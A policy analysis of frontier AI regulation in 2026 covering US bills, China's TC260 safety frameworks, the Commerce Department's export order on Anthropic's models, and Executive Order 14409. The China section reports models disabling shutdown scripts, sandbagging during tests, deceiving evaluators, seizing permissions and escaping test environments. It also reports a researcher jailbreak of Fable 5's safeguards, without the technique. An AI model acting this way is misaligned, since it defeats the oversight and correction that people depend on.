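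Other senators proposed simpler remedies. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, sought unanimous consent for a "kill switch" bill and failed (The Express Tribune, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, proposed permanently banning artificial superintelligence and creating a federal department to police the industry (Barrett, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026).

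| Federal proposal | Basis for oversight | Status at the end of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Compute, then risk of harm above fixed figures | Referred to two House committees on July 23; no floor vote |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Compute, then a list of adverse incidents | Referred to a Senate committee in September 2025; sponsors pressing for a vote |
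| Secure A.I. Development Act (S. 5061) | Ability at tasks that pose a serious risk | Introduced |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act | Frontier models, under standards set by a federal board | Blocked on September 29 |
| AI Emergency Button Act | An emergency "kill switch" | Blocked in mid-September |
| Sanders bill | A ban on superintelligence | Announced on September 23 |
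| Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune bill | Catastrophic risk | Still in negotiation |

LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists six sponsors for the House bill, three from each party. The bill had not come to a vote despite that support. In *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Saxena (2026) found in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. In *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, Solender (2026) reported that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders about their own proposal. Any of these proposals not enacted before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse. New York's amended RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

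## China's AI safety frameworks

China's main official text on AI risk groups dangers by their source, which can be flaws in the technology, the ways people use it, or its wider effects on society. American legislators instead define catastrophe by the number of deaths or the cost of the damage. The most detailed Chinese thresholds for dangerous capabilities come from a research laboratory and have no legal force.

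### Weapons knowledge and open models

China's official text is the AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260, a cybersecurity standards committee guided by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's lead AI regulator, issued the first version in 2024 and version 2.0 on September 15, 2025. Version 2.0 refined the classification of risks and added principles for grading them, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*.

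Version 2.0 warns of a loss of control over the "knowledge and capabilities" of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. China Daily explains that developers often train models on broad datasets that may include the basics of such weapons. The word "knowledge" makes this category wider than a capability threshold, because it covers a model that can recite the chemistry of nerve agents even if the model could not guide anyone through making one.

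The framework also notes that people could misuse models with published weights. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes growing concern about such misuse and about loss of control. Open-model misuse is an awkward subject for China, whose companies publish the best open models. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) notes that users can remove an open model's safeguards and that its developer cannot repair every copy, but also that outsiders can hardly inspect a closed model's rules.

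The Next Web reported in October 2026 that the Chinese developer Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from the training data of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model before release. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored only 33%, so the removal offset only a small part of the improvement between the two models.

### Grading a use instead of a model

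Version 2.0 grades risk by the application scenario, the system's level of intelligence and the scale of use. Version 3.0 keeps these three dimensions and matches safety measures to the grade.

Suppose a clothing shop and a provincial electricity company use the same model. The shop uses it to answer questions about sizes for 2,000 customers a month. The electricity company uses it to plan repairs and operate switches, which affects 40 million people. A framework that grades risk in this way can impose much stricter requirements on the electricity company, even though the model's capabilities are the same in both cases.

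Assessing a model's risk by its intended use works well for accidents, because the damage a faulty model does depends on what people have connected it to. It works less well for deliberate misuse, because a criminal can ask a shop's chatbot for help with a computer worm, whatever the shop installed it for. To catch that danger, someone has to test the model itself.

### Loss of control and cyberattack in version 3.0

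Version 2.0 made preventing loss of control one of its governing principles. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote that the principle was meant to guard against runaway risks that could threaten human survival, China Daily reported.

Version 3.0, which TC260 released on September 14, 2026, describes in more detail what losing control might look like. A model may break rules to finish a task, take permissions and resources that nobody gave it, deceive its evaluators or hide its real abilities. The framework cites industry reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts and models that deliberately underperformed when they detected a test. It also mentions models that escaped from a test environment and broke into real systems, a description that closely resembles the Hugging Face incident of July 2026.

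TC260 divides the cyber danger into three parts:

- attackers can carry out complex operations by giving instructions in ordinary language, and might build and spread autonomous cyberweapons;
- defenses that rely on fixed rules and known samples of malicious code may stop working;
- an agent with a legitimate task may decide on its own to attack another system, and in serious cases could cause widespread incidents without warning.

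The last item involves no human attacker, so a definition based on uplift would not cover it. The descriptions are useful for deciding what to test, but they do not specify how many systems a model must be able to break into or how well defended those systems must be. OpenAI's Critical threshold is vague on the same points, but it at least requires working exploits for unknown flaws.

### Which rules bind developers

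The framework isn't mandatory. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen Yuheng of the China University of Political Science and Law calls it a benchmark that regulators may follow when overseeing AI products.

The binding rules are older and have a different focus. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) describes the Interim Measures of August 2023, which cover generative AI services offered to the public. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilize people, its provider must register the model and pass a security assessment before release. The provider must show, among other things, that the model upholds "core socialist values", avoids discrimination and respects individual rights.

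Chinese regulation addresses social stability through this assessment, which is triggered by the ability to influence the public. OpenAI dropped that ability from its own thresholds in 2025, and the EU's Code treats it as dangerous only when the manipulation is harmful. The Chinese trigger does not depend on deception or on the size of the harm, so a chatbot that accurately described a protest could raise concern. The rules would not cover a model that a company uses only in its own laboratory, even if the model could design a pathogen.

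A national standard issued in April 2025, with the status "recommended", gives more exact instructions for testing. It covers 31 kinds of risk in areas such as content, discrimination, commercial fairness and reliability. In October 2025, China amended its Cybersecurity Law to mention the monitoring and assessment of AI risks. Zhang and colleagues conclude that Chinese rules mostly address harmful content and security problems rather than catastrophes. But the rules have already made registration and testing before release routine, so the government could add tests for weapons or cyber capabilities without creating a new procedure.

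In April 2026, TC260 listed agent safety and the grading of AI applications among its priorities for the year, according to Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China. Wang Zhiwei, an official at a technical center of the Cyberspace Administration, said in September that China urgently needed regular professional testing of models' guardrails, according to *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on China National Radio's website, 央广网.

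These documents also treat national security more broadly than American ones do. TC260 includes threats to national security and to human survival among the risks that call for prompt action. It also counts foreign export controls as a safety risk because they could cut off China's supply of chips and software, whereas the US government uses such controls to keep dangerous capabilities away from rivals.

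### AI in China's emergency plans

China includes AI in the emergency response system it uses for floods and epidemics. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, infectious diseases and data security as areas that need monitoring and prevention. Two months later, President Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership body, that China should set up technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response for AI.

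In September 2025, TC260 turned this into guidelines for companies that offer generative AI. The guidelines sort incidents into ten types and four severity levels. The response follows the four phases of China's emergency law: prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction.

A severity level describes an incident that has happened or is under way, while a capability threshold is meant to apply before one occurs. Zhang and colleagues propose combining the two. A developer would publish a safety framework during the prevention phase and repeat the framework's tests at set intervals during the monitoring phase. They want regulators to make such frameworks compulsory for frontier developers.

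The researchers define an AI catastrophe as starting at dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage. They chose this threshold partly to match the most severe tier in China's plan for natural disasters, and it is also close to the figures in California's SB 53. TC260 has not adopted their definition.

The proposal has a practical advantage in China, where local officials and companies already know the four phases. But it would depend on developers testing thoroughly and reporting bad results, and their record so far is poor. Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024. A Concordia AI survey cited by Zhang and colleagues found that only three of 13 Chinese developers had published the results of risk evaluations. None of the three Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had published the safety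 framework it promised.

Chinese regulators have restricted an AI system without needing a capability threshold. In early 2026, OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, spread quickly through Chinese technology companies and local governments. The national cybersecurity response center warned that it might misunderstand an instruction and delete important emails or production data. Central regulators soon restricted its use in government agencies and state-owned enterprises. They didn't need a threshold because the problem was the agent's excessive permissions, and its abilities were modest.

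### Yellow lines and red lines

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a nonprofit research institute, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, published their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025 as a model for developers to adopt. It is the Chinese document closest to the safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

A yellow line is an early warning, and a red line marks a risk that the framework considers unacceptable. Together they create three zones.

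| Zone | Where the model stands | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Below the yellow line | Deploy as usual and keep monitoring |
| Yellow | Past the yellow line but short of the red one | Strengthen safeguards and control deployment |
| Red | Past the red line | Suspend development, deployment or both |

One of the biological red lines is "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents". The framework pairs it with tests such as WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on knowledge related to biological weapons, and LAB-Bench, which covers practical research tasks such as interpreting protocols and DNA sequences.

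Evaluators place a model in a zone by considering its capability, the setting in which people use it, and the source of the threat together. For example, if a new model found more errors in written laboratory protocols than trained biologists do, evaluators would put it in the yellow zone as an early warning, and the developer would limit access to the relevant functions. To move it to the red zone, evaluators would need evidence that it removes a real barrier, such as evidence that untrained people can use it to obtain and grow a dangerous virus. The same test score would be more worrying if the developer planned to publish the model's weights.

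High scores on these tests, as on the companies' written biology tests, do not show what people can do with the model's help. The red line also lacks a baseline and, like Executive Order 14110, does not say how much lower the barrier must be.

In 2025, the laboratory tested frontier models in seven areas, including cyber offense, persuasion, self-replication and collusion between AI systems. No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyber offense or uncontrolled AI research. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion. In biology and chemistry, the laboratory could not rule out that most models belonged in the yellow zone. Anthropic and OpenAI reached the same position about their own models that year.

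Those results are out of date. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported in August 2026 that the risk indices on its separate monitoring platform had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. In May, it had found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating.

In November 2025, government-linked researchers at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology reported on 15 code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Qwen and rated two of them high risk. One of their measures was how often non-professionals succeeded in generating complete attack code. This is a good measure because it specifies the user and the task, which the official framework seldom does.

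The distinction between research and official policy may not last. Shanghai AI Laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, chairs a standards group whose vice-chairs come from government-linked bodies. At the group's first meeting in March 2026, he called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". If yellow and red lines are added to Chinese standards, it may well be through this group.

### A definition of the frontier without compute

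The most recent attempt at a definition is the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published in November. It has contributors from Alibaba Cloud, Huawei, the University of Cambridge and the French nonprofit SaferAI, among many others. The Cyberspace Administration organizes the conference, but the report states that it represents no country's or institution's position.

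The document defines frontier AI as models "at the frontier of capability in general-purpose or specialized domains", along with the agents and robots that people build on them. It deliberately sets no threshold for parameters or training compute, and the boundary can move as models gain new tools and permissions. A small biology model could therefore count, which addresses Governor Newsom's objection that SB 1047 focused only on the largest and most expensive models. But this definition is less certain than a compute threshold, so a regulator would have to write a separate rule to decide which models count.

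The World Internet Conference report sorts risks by their effects into five areas: crime and misuse, the reliability of information, critical systems, long-term social effects, and catastrophic or existential risks. For consequences that are widespread and hard to reverse, it recommends tests for dangerous capabilities before deployment, thresholds set in advance, and ways for people to take over or shut the system down. It also examined how prepared 24 countries were and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses.

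The report leaves out military uses of AI, though it acknowledges that they are an important part of AI safety. This probably made it easier for Chinese and foreign experts to write it together. But it still lists effects on "strategic security" under catastrophic risks, which readers cannot assess without knowing how armies use AI. The EU's AI Act has a similar exclusion, so both leave the most sensitive uses for governments to settle with each other.

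### What the United States and China put in writing

In 2024, Presidents Xi and Biden agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to fire nuclear weapons, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks*. The agreement covers one decision about one kind of weapon, so both sides can understand what would violate it.

The 2026 talks covered more topics in less precise language. After Xi visited Washington in September, the White House announced a channel for communicating about incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after the Trump administration's term for AI. Xi said that AI must stay under human control. Neither government agreed to slow development, according to *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (SCSP, 2026). China's foreign ministry had dismissed American executives' calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering".

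Xi and Trump discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (November 2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...*, found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks. Without a text, it is unclear whether "involved" means that an officer chooses each target or only switches the system on. It is also unclear whether the promise covers cyber operations, which can end before an officer reads the first alert.

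## The June 2026 export order on Anthropic's models

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny every foreign national access to two newly released models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. In its letter, the department cited a risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would obtain them. No published rule set a capability level at which the department could issue such an order. The dispute grew out of Anthropic's decision in April that an earlier model was too dangerous to release widely.

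### Why Anthropic held back Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives the model's cyber abilities as the main reason. With very little human steering, Mythos Preview could find zero-day flaws in major operating systems and browsers and, in many cases, turn them into working exploits.

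Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how, instead of releasing the model generally, the company gave it to eleven partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and more than 40 other organizations so they could find and repair flaws in their own software. One flaw, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by June 2 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws and the company was adding about 150 organizations.

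A footnote in the system card states that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". That policy has no cyber threshold, so the company made the decision outside it.

### What the tests measured

Anthropic's own tests left little room to measure further progress. The UK's AI Security Institute ran harder tests and reported the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index and compared Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025.

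| Test | Source | Mythos Preview | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench, 35 capture-the-flag challenges | Anthropic | 100% | Test saturated |
| CyberGym, reproducing 1,507 known flaws from a description | Anthropic | 83% | Claude Opus 4.6: 67% |
| Expert capture-the-flag tasks | AI Security Institute | 73% | No model could do any before April 2025 |
| "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | AI Security Institute | 22 steps on average | Claude Opus 4.6: 16 steps |
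| Index of cyber benchmarks | Epoch AI | About 7 months ahead of trend | GPT-5.5: 2 to 3 months ahead |

Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole simulated attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The institute estimates that a human would need 20 hours. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the result shows that the model can complete the attack but not how reliably. The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them, but could not say whether it could attack well-defended ones.

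In May, the institute tested a newer version. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that this version completed the company attack in six of ten attempts and a second simulation, which the first version had never finished, in three of ten. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's partners had been using the stronger version since April, so the institute's first figures understated the capabilities available to them.

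Epoch AI separates finding flaws from exploiting them. It found a clear jump in exploitation but weaker evidence of a jump in discovery. Reports of serious flaws at 21 organizations ran 262% above the 2025 baseline in May, but Project Glasswing had also sharply increased spending on the search. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily audited piece of software that other AI tools had already scanned. Anthropic's researchers drew a similar distinction in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), where they wrote that they were most worried about the model's ability to build exploits and combine them into complete attacks.

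### One model in two versions

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of Glasswing partners. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5's classifiers block many requests about cybersecurity and biology and pass them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards because professional defenders need the functions that Fable 5 blocks.

The US and UK governments had both examined Fable 5 before its release, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters reporter Freifeld that the US government had approved the release. The US government reversed its position three days later.

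### The directive of June 12

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday. It required a license for each transfer of either model to a foreign person and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* (2026) lists four kinds of transfer:

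- sending the model out of the United States;
- sending it from one foreign country to another;
- passing it on within a foreign country;
- releasing it to a foreign person inside the United States.

The last kind is a "deemed export". If a Canadian engineer on a work visa in Ohio typed a question into Fable 5, Commerce would treat the exchange as an export to Canada. The rule also applied to Anthropic's foreign employees, and the company might have needed some of them to fix the problem.

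The letter took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the company had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people.

Lutnick did not explain in his letter which facts had led Commerce to see a danger. Anthropic later confirmed that the directive followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards.

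### "Is informed" letters and the legal basis

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a private notice requiring one company to get a license for a particular export. Such a letter takes effect without a draft rule or public comment. Commerce had often used these letters to block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to Chinese buyers. Because Commerce can base them on what a foreign user might do with a product, they can cover ordinary commercial goods that are not on any control list.

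At first, outsiders had to infer which power Commerce had used. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) considered the most likely one to be the department's power under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to require licenses for activities that may involve developing weapons of mass destruction. That power had already been applied to commercial chips, and it could plausibly apply to a commercial model if officials thought a foreign weapons program might use the model.

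The inference correctly identified the law but was wrong about the danger. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* reports that Bloomberg published the letter on June 16. The letter cited a rule on military intelligence, which lets the Commerce Department require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach a military-intelligence user in certain countries. It also cited the department's authority under the 2018 law to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

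Both provisions are a poor fit for a chatbot. Export rules define "technology" as information required to develop, produce or use some other item, and Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the letter identifies no such item. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that a model's answers might qualify as technology if they help someone build tools for a cyberattack. But the letter restricted the models themselves, regardless of what questions they were answering.

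Commerce also had to treat the use of a model as an export. A customer who types a question into Fable 5 receives text, while the weights stay on a server. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that remote use of cloud software is not an export. In January 2026, the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that Commerce did not already have that power. For AI models, the Biden administration's diffusion rule had controlled only the weights.

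Commerce could reply that customers can copy a model's abilities through distillation. According to the Harvard Law Review, the treatment of ordinary software sets a precedent that weakens this argument. The rules do not count giving a foreigner the version of a program that a computer runs as a deemed export, even though engineers can laboriously reconstruct the human-readable source code from it.

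The order's worldwide scope is also hard to derive from a rule about certain countries. A Chinese intelligence officer could use a front company in Germany, which is a reason to look beyond China but a weak reason to require a license for every German.

Restricting only the weights, which are the technology itself, would have been easier to defend legally, but it would have affected some of Anthropic's staff and almost none of its customers. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to overturn the directive. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so the case may not settle the legal question.

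### The security case and Anthropic's objections

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, publicly gave the government's side. According to Rozenshtein, Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government demonstrated the bypass, and that Anthropic refused when officials asked it to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Sacks said the bypass allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon". Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* cites an official who also said the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

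Anthropic's own statements support this case. The company had said that Mythos-class models surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. If safeguards were all that kept the public from using those abilities, a way around the safeguards mattered more than it would in an ordinary chatbot. Officials also had reason to act before they had proof of harm, because a bypass can spread online within hours.

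Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and had exposed only a few minor flaws, all already known. It said that in thousands of hours of attempts, no tester had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. It argued that probably no developer could make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, so a rule that withdrew a model over one narrow bypass would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

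Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports later tests in which Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, could identify the same flaws. Amazon's report also included one demonstration of an exploit, which every model Anthropic tried could reproduce, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. A foreign intelligence service would therefore have gained almost nothing from this bypass, so its marginal risk was small.

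Anthropic had an interest in that result, but anyone with access to the other models and the report could check it. The more serious limitation is that the tests covered only what Amazon's researchers had obtained, and a determined attacker might have got further. That possibility justified a rapid repair and closer monitoring, but not restricting Mythos 5. Vetted partners were meant to use Mythos 5 without many of Fable 5's safeguards, so a flaw in those safeguards revealed nothing new about it.

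Nationality was also a poor indicator of danger, because the bypass would have worked equally well for an American criminal, whom an export rule does not cover. The shutdown took the models away from people repairing software. Freifeld reported that more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions.

Two days before the directive, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory third-party testing for cyber, biological, loss-of-control and automated-research risks, according to *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026). He also wanted the government to be able to block dangerous models, with protection against arbitrary decisions. Anthropic complained that the directive followed no such process, but did not object to government power over releases in itself.

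### How Anthropic got the models back

Access returned in two stages. On June 26, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations and their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. He kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 remained unavailable, so for four days the version with more safeguards was more restricted. This makes sense if the government was judging who would use the model, since it knew the approved organizations but could not know Fable 5's users.

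On June 30, after 18 days, Commerce removed the license requirement for both models, and Fable 5 became available again the next day. According to *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026), Anthropic agreed to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use of the two models, and work with the government on how it releases current and future models. Commerce can reimpose the controls if the company does not meet these commitments or if circumstances change.

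Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, which blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but interrupted harmless programming work more often. According to the company, testers at CAISI agreed that both the new safeguards and those in place when Commerce acted were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with staff and computing power for joint research.

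None of these terms specifies what a model must be able to do before Commerce restricts it again. Anthropic began drafting a partial answer with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others, in the form of a scale for rating jailbreaks. It has four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools;
- how many kinds of attack it helps with;
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack;
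- how easily others can find it.

Amazon's finding would score low on the first criterion because weaker models could do the same things. But "existing tools" include other AI models, so the same jailbreak would score lower as ordinary models get better at hacking. This would allow the accepted level of risk to rise over time.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

While Anthropic negotiated, OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6. The White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy asked OpenAI to release the model first to a small group of partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

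OpenAI complied, and on June 26 it offered the three versions, Sol, Terra and Luna, to around 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Chief executive Sam Altman told employees that the government was approving access customer by customer, Quartz (2026) reported. Altman publicly called the limited launch "bad news", and OpenAI said such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from defenders and other users, Cybersecurity Dive reported.

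Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI described its own arrangement as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. No order compelled OpenAI to wait, but it had just seen Anthropic lose two models overnight. The administration cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch on July 8, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).

As in Anthropic's case, the public did not learn which ability caused concern or what result would have satisfied the government. But the request had a practical advantage over the June 12 directive, because holding back a model before launch costs its developer some sales, while withdrawing one after launch also disrupts every customer who has built something on it.

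### Did the government single out Anthropic?

Anthropic and the administration were already in conflict. The company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and in March the Pentagon had designated it a supply-chain risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export directive. The government reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities, even though GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws. Dean Ball, who had briefly worked on AI policy for the administration, said it was impossible to tell whether the directive was "lawfare against Anthropic" or extreme hawkishness on security (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

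Other evidence fits a less personal explanation. Anthropic had described Mythos as dangerous in its own announcements, and one cybersecurity researcher told followers that a government would eventually take such a company at its word. Mythos Preview was also further ahead of the trend in exploitation than GPT-5.5 was. Two weeks after the directive, the White House restrained OpenAI as well. The methods may have differed because OpenAI accepted a request and Anthropic, according to the government, turned one down.

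Four House members, two from each party, asked in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) whether the dangerous ability was unique to one developer, whether Commerce had tested every model against the same standard, and when the department had first raised its concerns with Anthropic. One signatory, Jay Obernolte, introduced the FRONTIER Act the following month.

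Jeffrey Kessler, who heads Commerce's export-control bureau, defended the directive at a House hearing in July. He said it was based on "our evaluation of the risks" and not on a phone call, and pointed to CAISI as the body that assesses models, S&P Global (2026) reported. The State, Defense and Energy departments had not formally reviewed the decision, and Kessler said the law did not require them to. He added that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not cooperate with the voluntary process that Trump created by executive order on June 2.

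Given the GPT-5.6 request, hostility to Anthropic was probably not the whole explanation, but it may still have been the reason for choosing the harsher tool. A published threshold would have let outsiders check whether GPT-5.5 had crossed it, as Fable 5 had.

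## Executive Order 14409 and the classified cyber threshold

On June 2, 2026, President Trump ordered a capability threshold for AI models that are good at hacking, in Executive Order 14409. Other officials were already working on the threshold when the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models ten days later. The order puts the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's code-breaking agency, in charge of the threshold. The tests for it are classified, and the order doesn't mention training compute or specify how capable a model must be to cross the threshold.

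### How Section 3 works

The order's text, in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), gave officials 60 days, until August 1, to build the system. The Treasury Department, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lead the work. They must consult NIST, the parent agency of CAISI, but NIST does not share the lead. Section 3 sets out five steps:

1. Officials develop a classified set of benchmarks, or standard tests, for a model's "advanced cyber capabilities".
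2. The NSA's director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director first consults the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, other defense officials.
3. A developer may ask the government whether a model still under development meets the designation.
4. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
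5. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get early access so they can strengthen critical infrastructure.

The section ends with a clause stating that nothing in it authorizes a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models.

The 30-day period ends when the model is released to partners, which may be well before the public release. If a developer plans to give a model to banks and power companies on October 1 and to everyone else on November 1, the government's early access could start on September 1. Because 30 days is a maximum, a developer that offered only three days would still satisfy the order's wording. Even 30 days may be too short for a hard case, since OpenAI needed 25 days to settle Astra's rating with full access to its own model.

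A developer whose model crosses the threshold does not have to add safeguards or delay its release. The order also treats such models as useful for defense. Section 2 directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview in April followed the same reasoning.

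### What the missing definition leaves open

In July, the Congressional Research Service told Congress that the order does not define "covered frontier model". The order supplies three of the seven parts of a complete definition: the domain, who decides, and the consequences. It omits the level of ability, type of user, baseline and size of harm.

Because the threshold is classified, outsiders can't tell whether the NSA measures what a model can do alone, as OpenAI's Critical level does, or how much the model helps a person. They also can't tell whether the threshold is fixed, in which case it would eventually cover most new models, or rises as the best models improve, like the EU's definition of high-impact capabilities.

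The restriction to cyber capabilities is public, and it makes the order much narrower than Executive Order 14110. The order would not cover a model that could guide someone through making a pathogen but was poor at hacking. The Congressional Research Service sees a continuing shift from AI safety, such as aligning models with human values, to AI security.

Commentators have filled the gap with their own definitions. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, describes covered models as general-purpose ones that "match or exceed" today's most advanced, which is almost the Bletchley Declaration's wording for frontier AI. That description would include a leading model with weak hacking skills, which the order's cyber test would exclude.

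### The framework that the White House withheld

According to the Center for American Progress, the administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August and declined to publish it. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported on August 5 that the safety measures were secret and that lawmakers had attacked the administration's "ad-hoc" strategy. Several senators wrote to the administration asking for details.

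The government has not published a list of the companies taking part. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*, reported on August 27 that the NSA's deputy director did not name them. The NSA's wish for access to "all" models goes further than the order, which offers access only to covered ones. The practical reason is that nobody can tell which models pass a secret test without running it. Under the order, a developer that never asks for a determination may never learn that its model is covered.

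CAISI separately has voluntary testing agreements with five developers. The Congressional Research Service notes that the earliest agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, did not provide for public transparency about the tests. Two federal bodies can therefore test the same developer's models without either having to publish its findings.

On June 5, Trump signed a related document, National Security Presidential Memorandum-11, meant to speed up the use of AI for national security. It directs agencies to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals" and to work with companies on protecting data centers. It also requires the AI systems that agencies adopt to be reliable and controllable.

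The two documents give the NSA conflicting interests. The agency judges whether a model's hacking skills are dangerous, but it also breaks into foreign computers and has reason to want those skills for itself. It could overstate a danger to get early access, or say little about a capability it hopes to exploit. No public evidence shows that it has done either, but secrecy would make both hard to detect.

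### The case for a secret threshold

A published test would show adversaries what the United States considers dangerous. It could also reveal what the NSA finds difficult, and therefore something about the skills of its own hackers. If the benchmarks use unpatched flaws, publishing them would effectively give attackers instructions.

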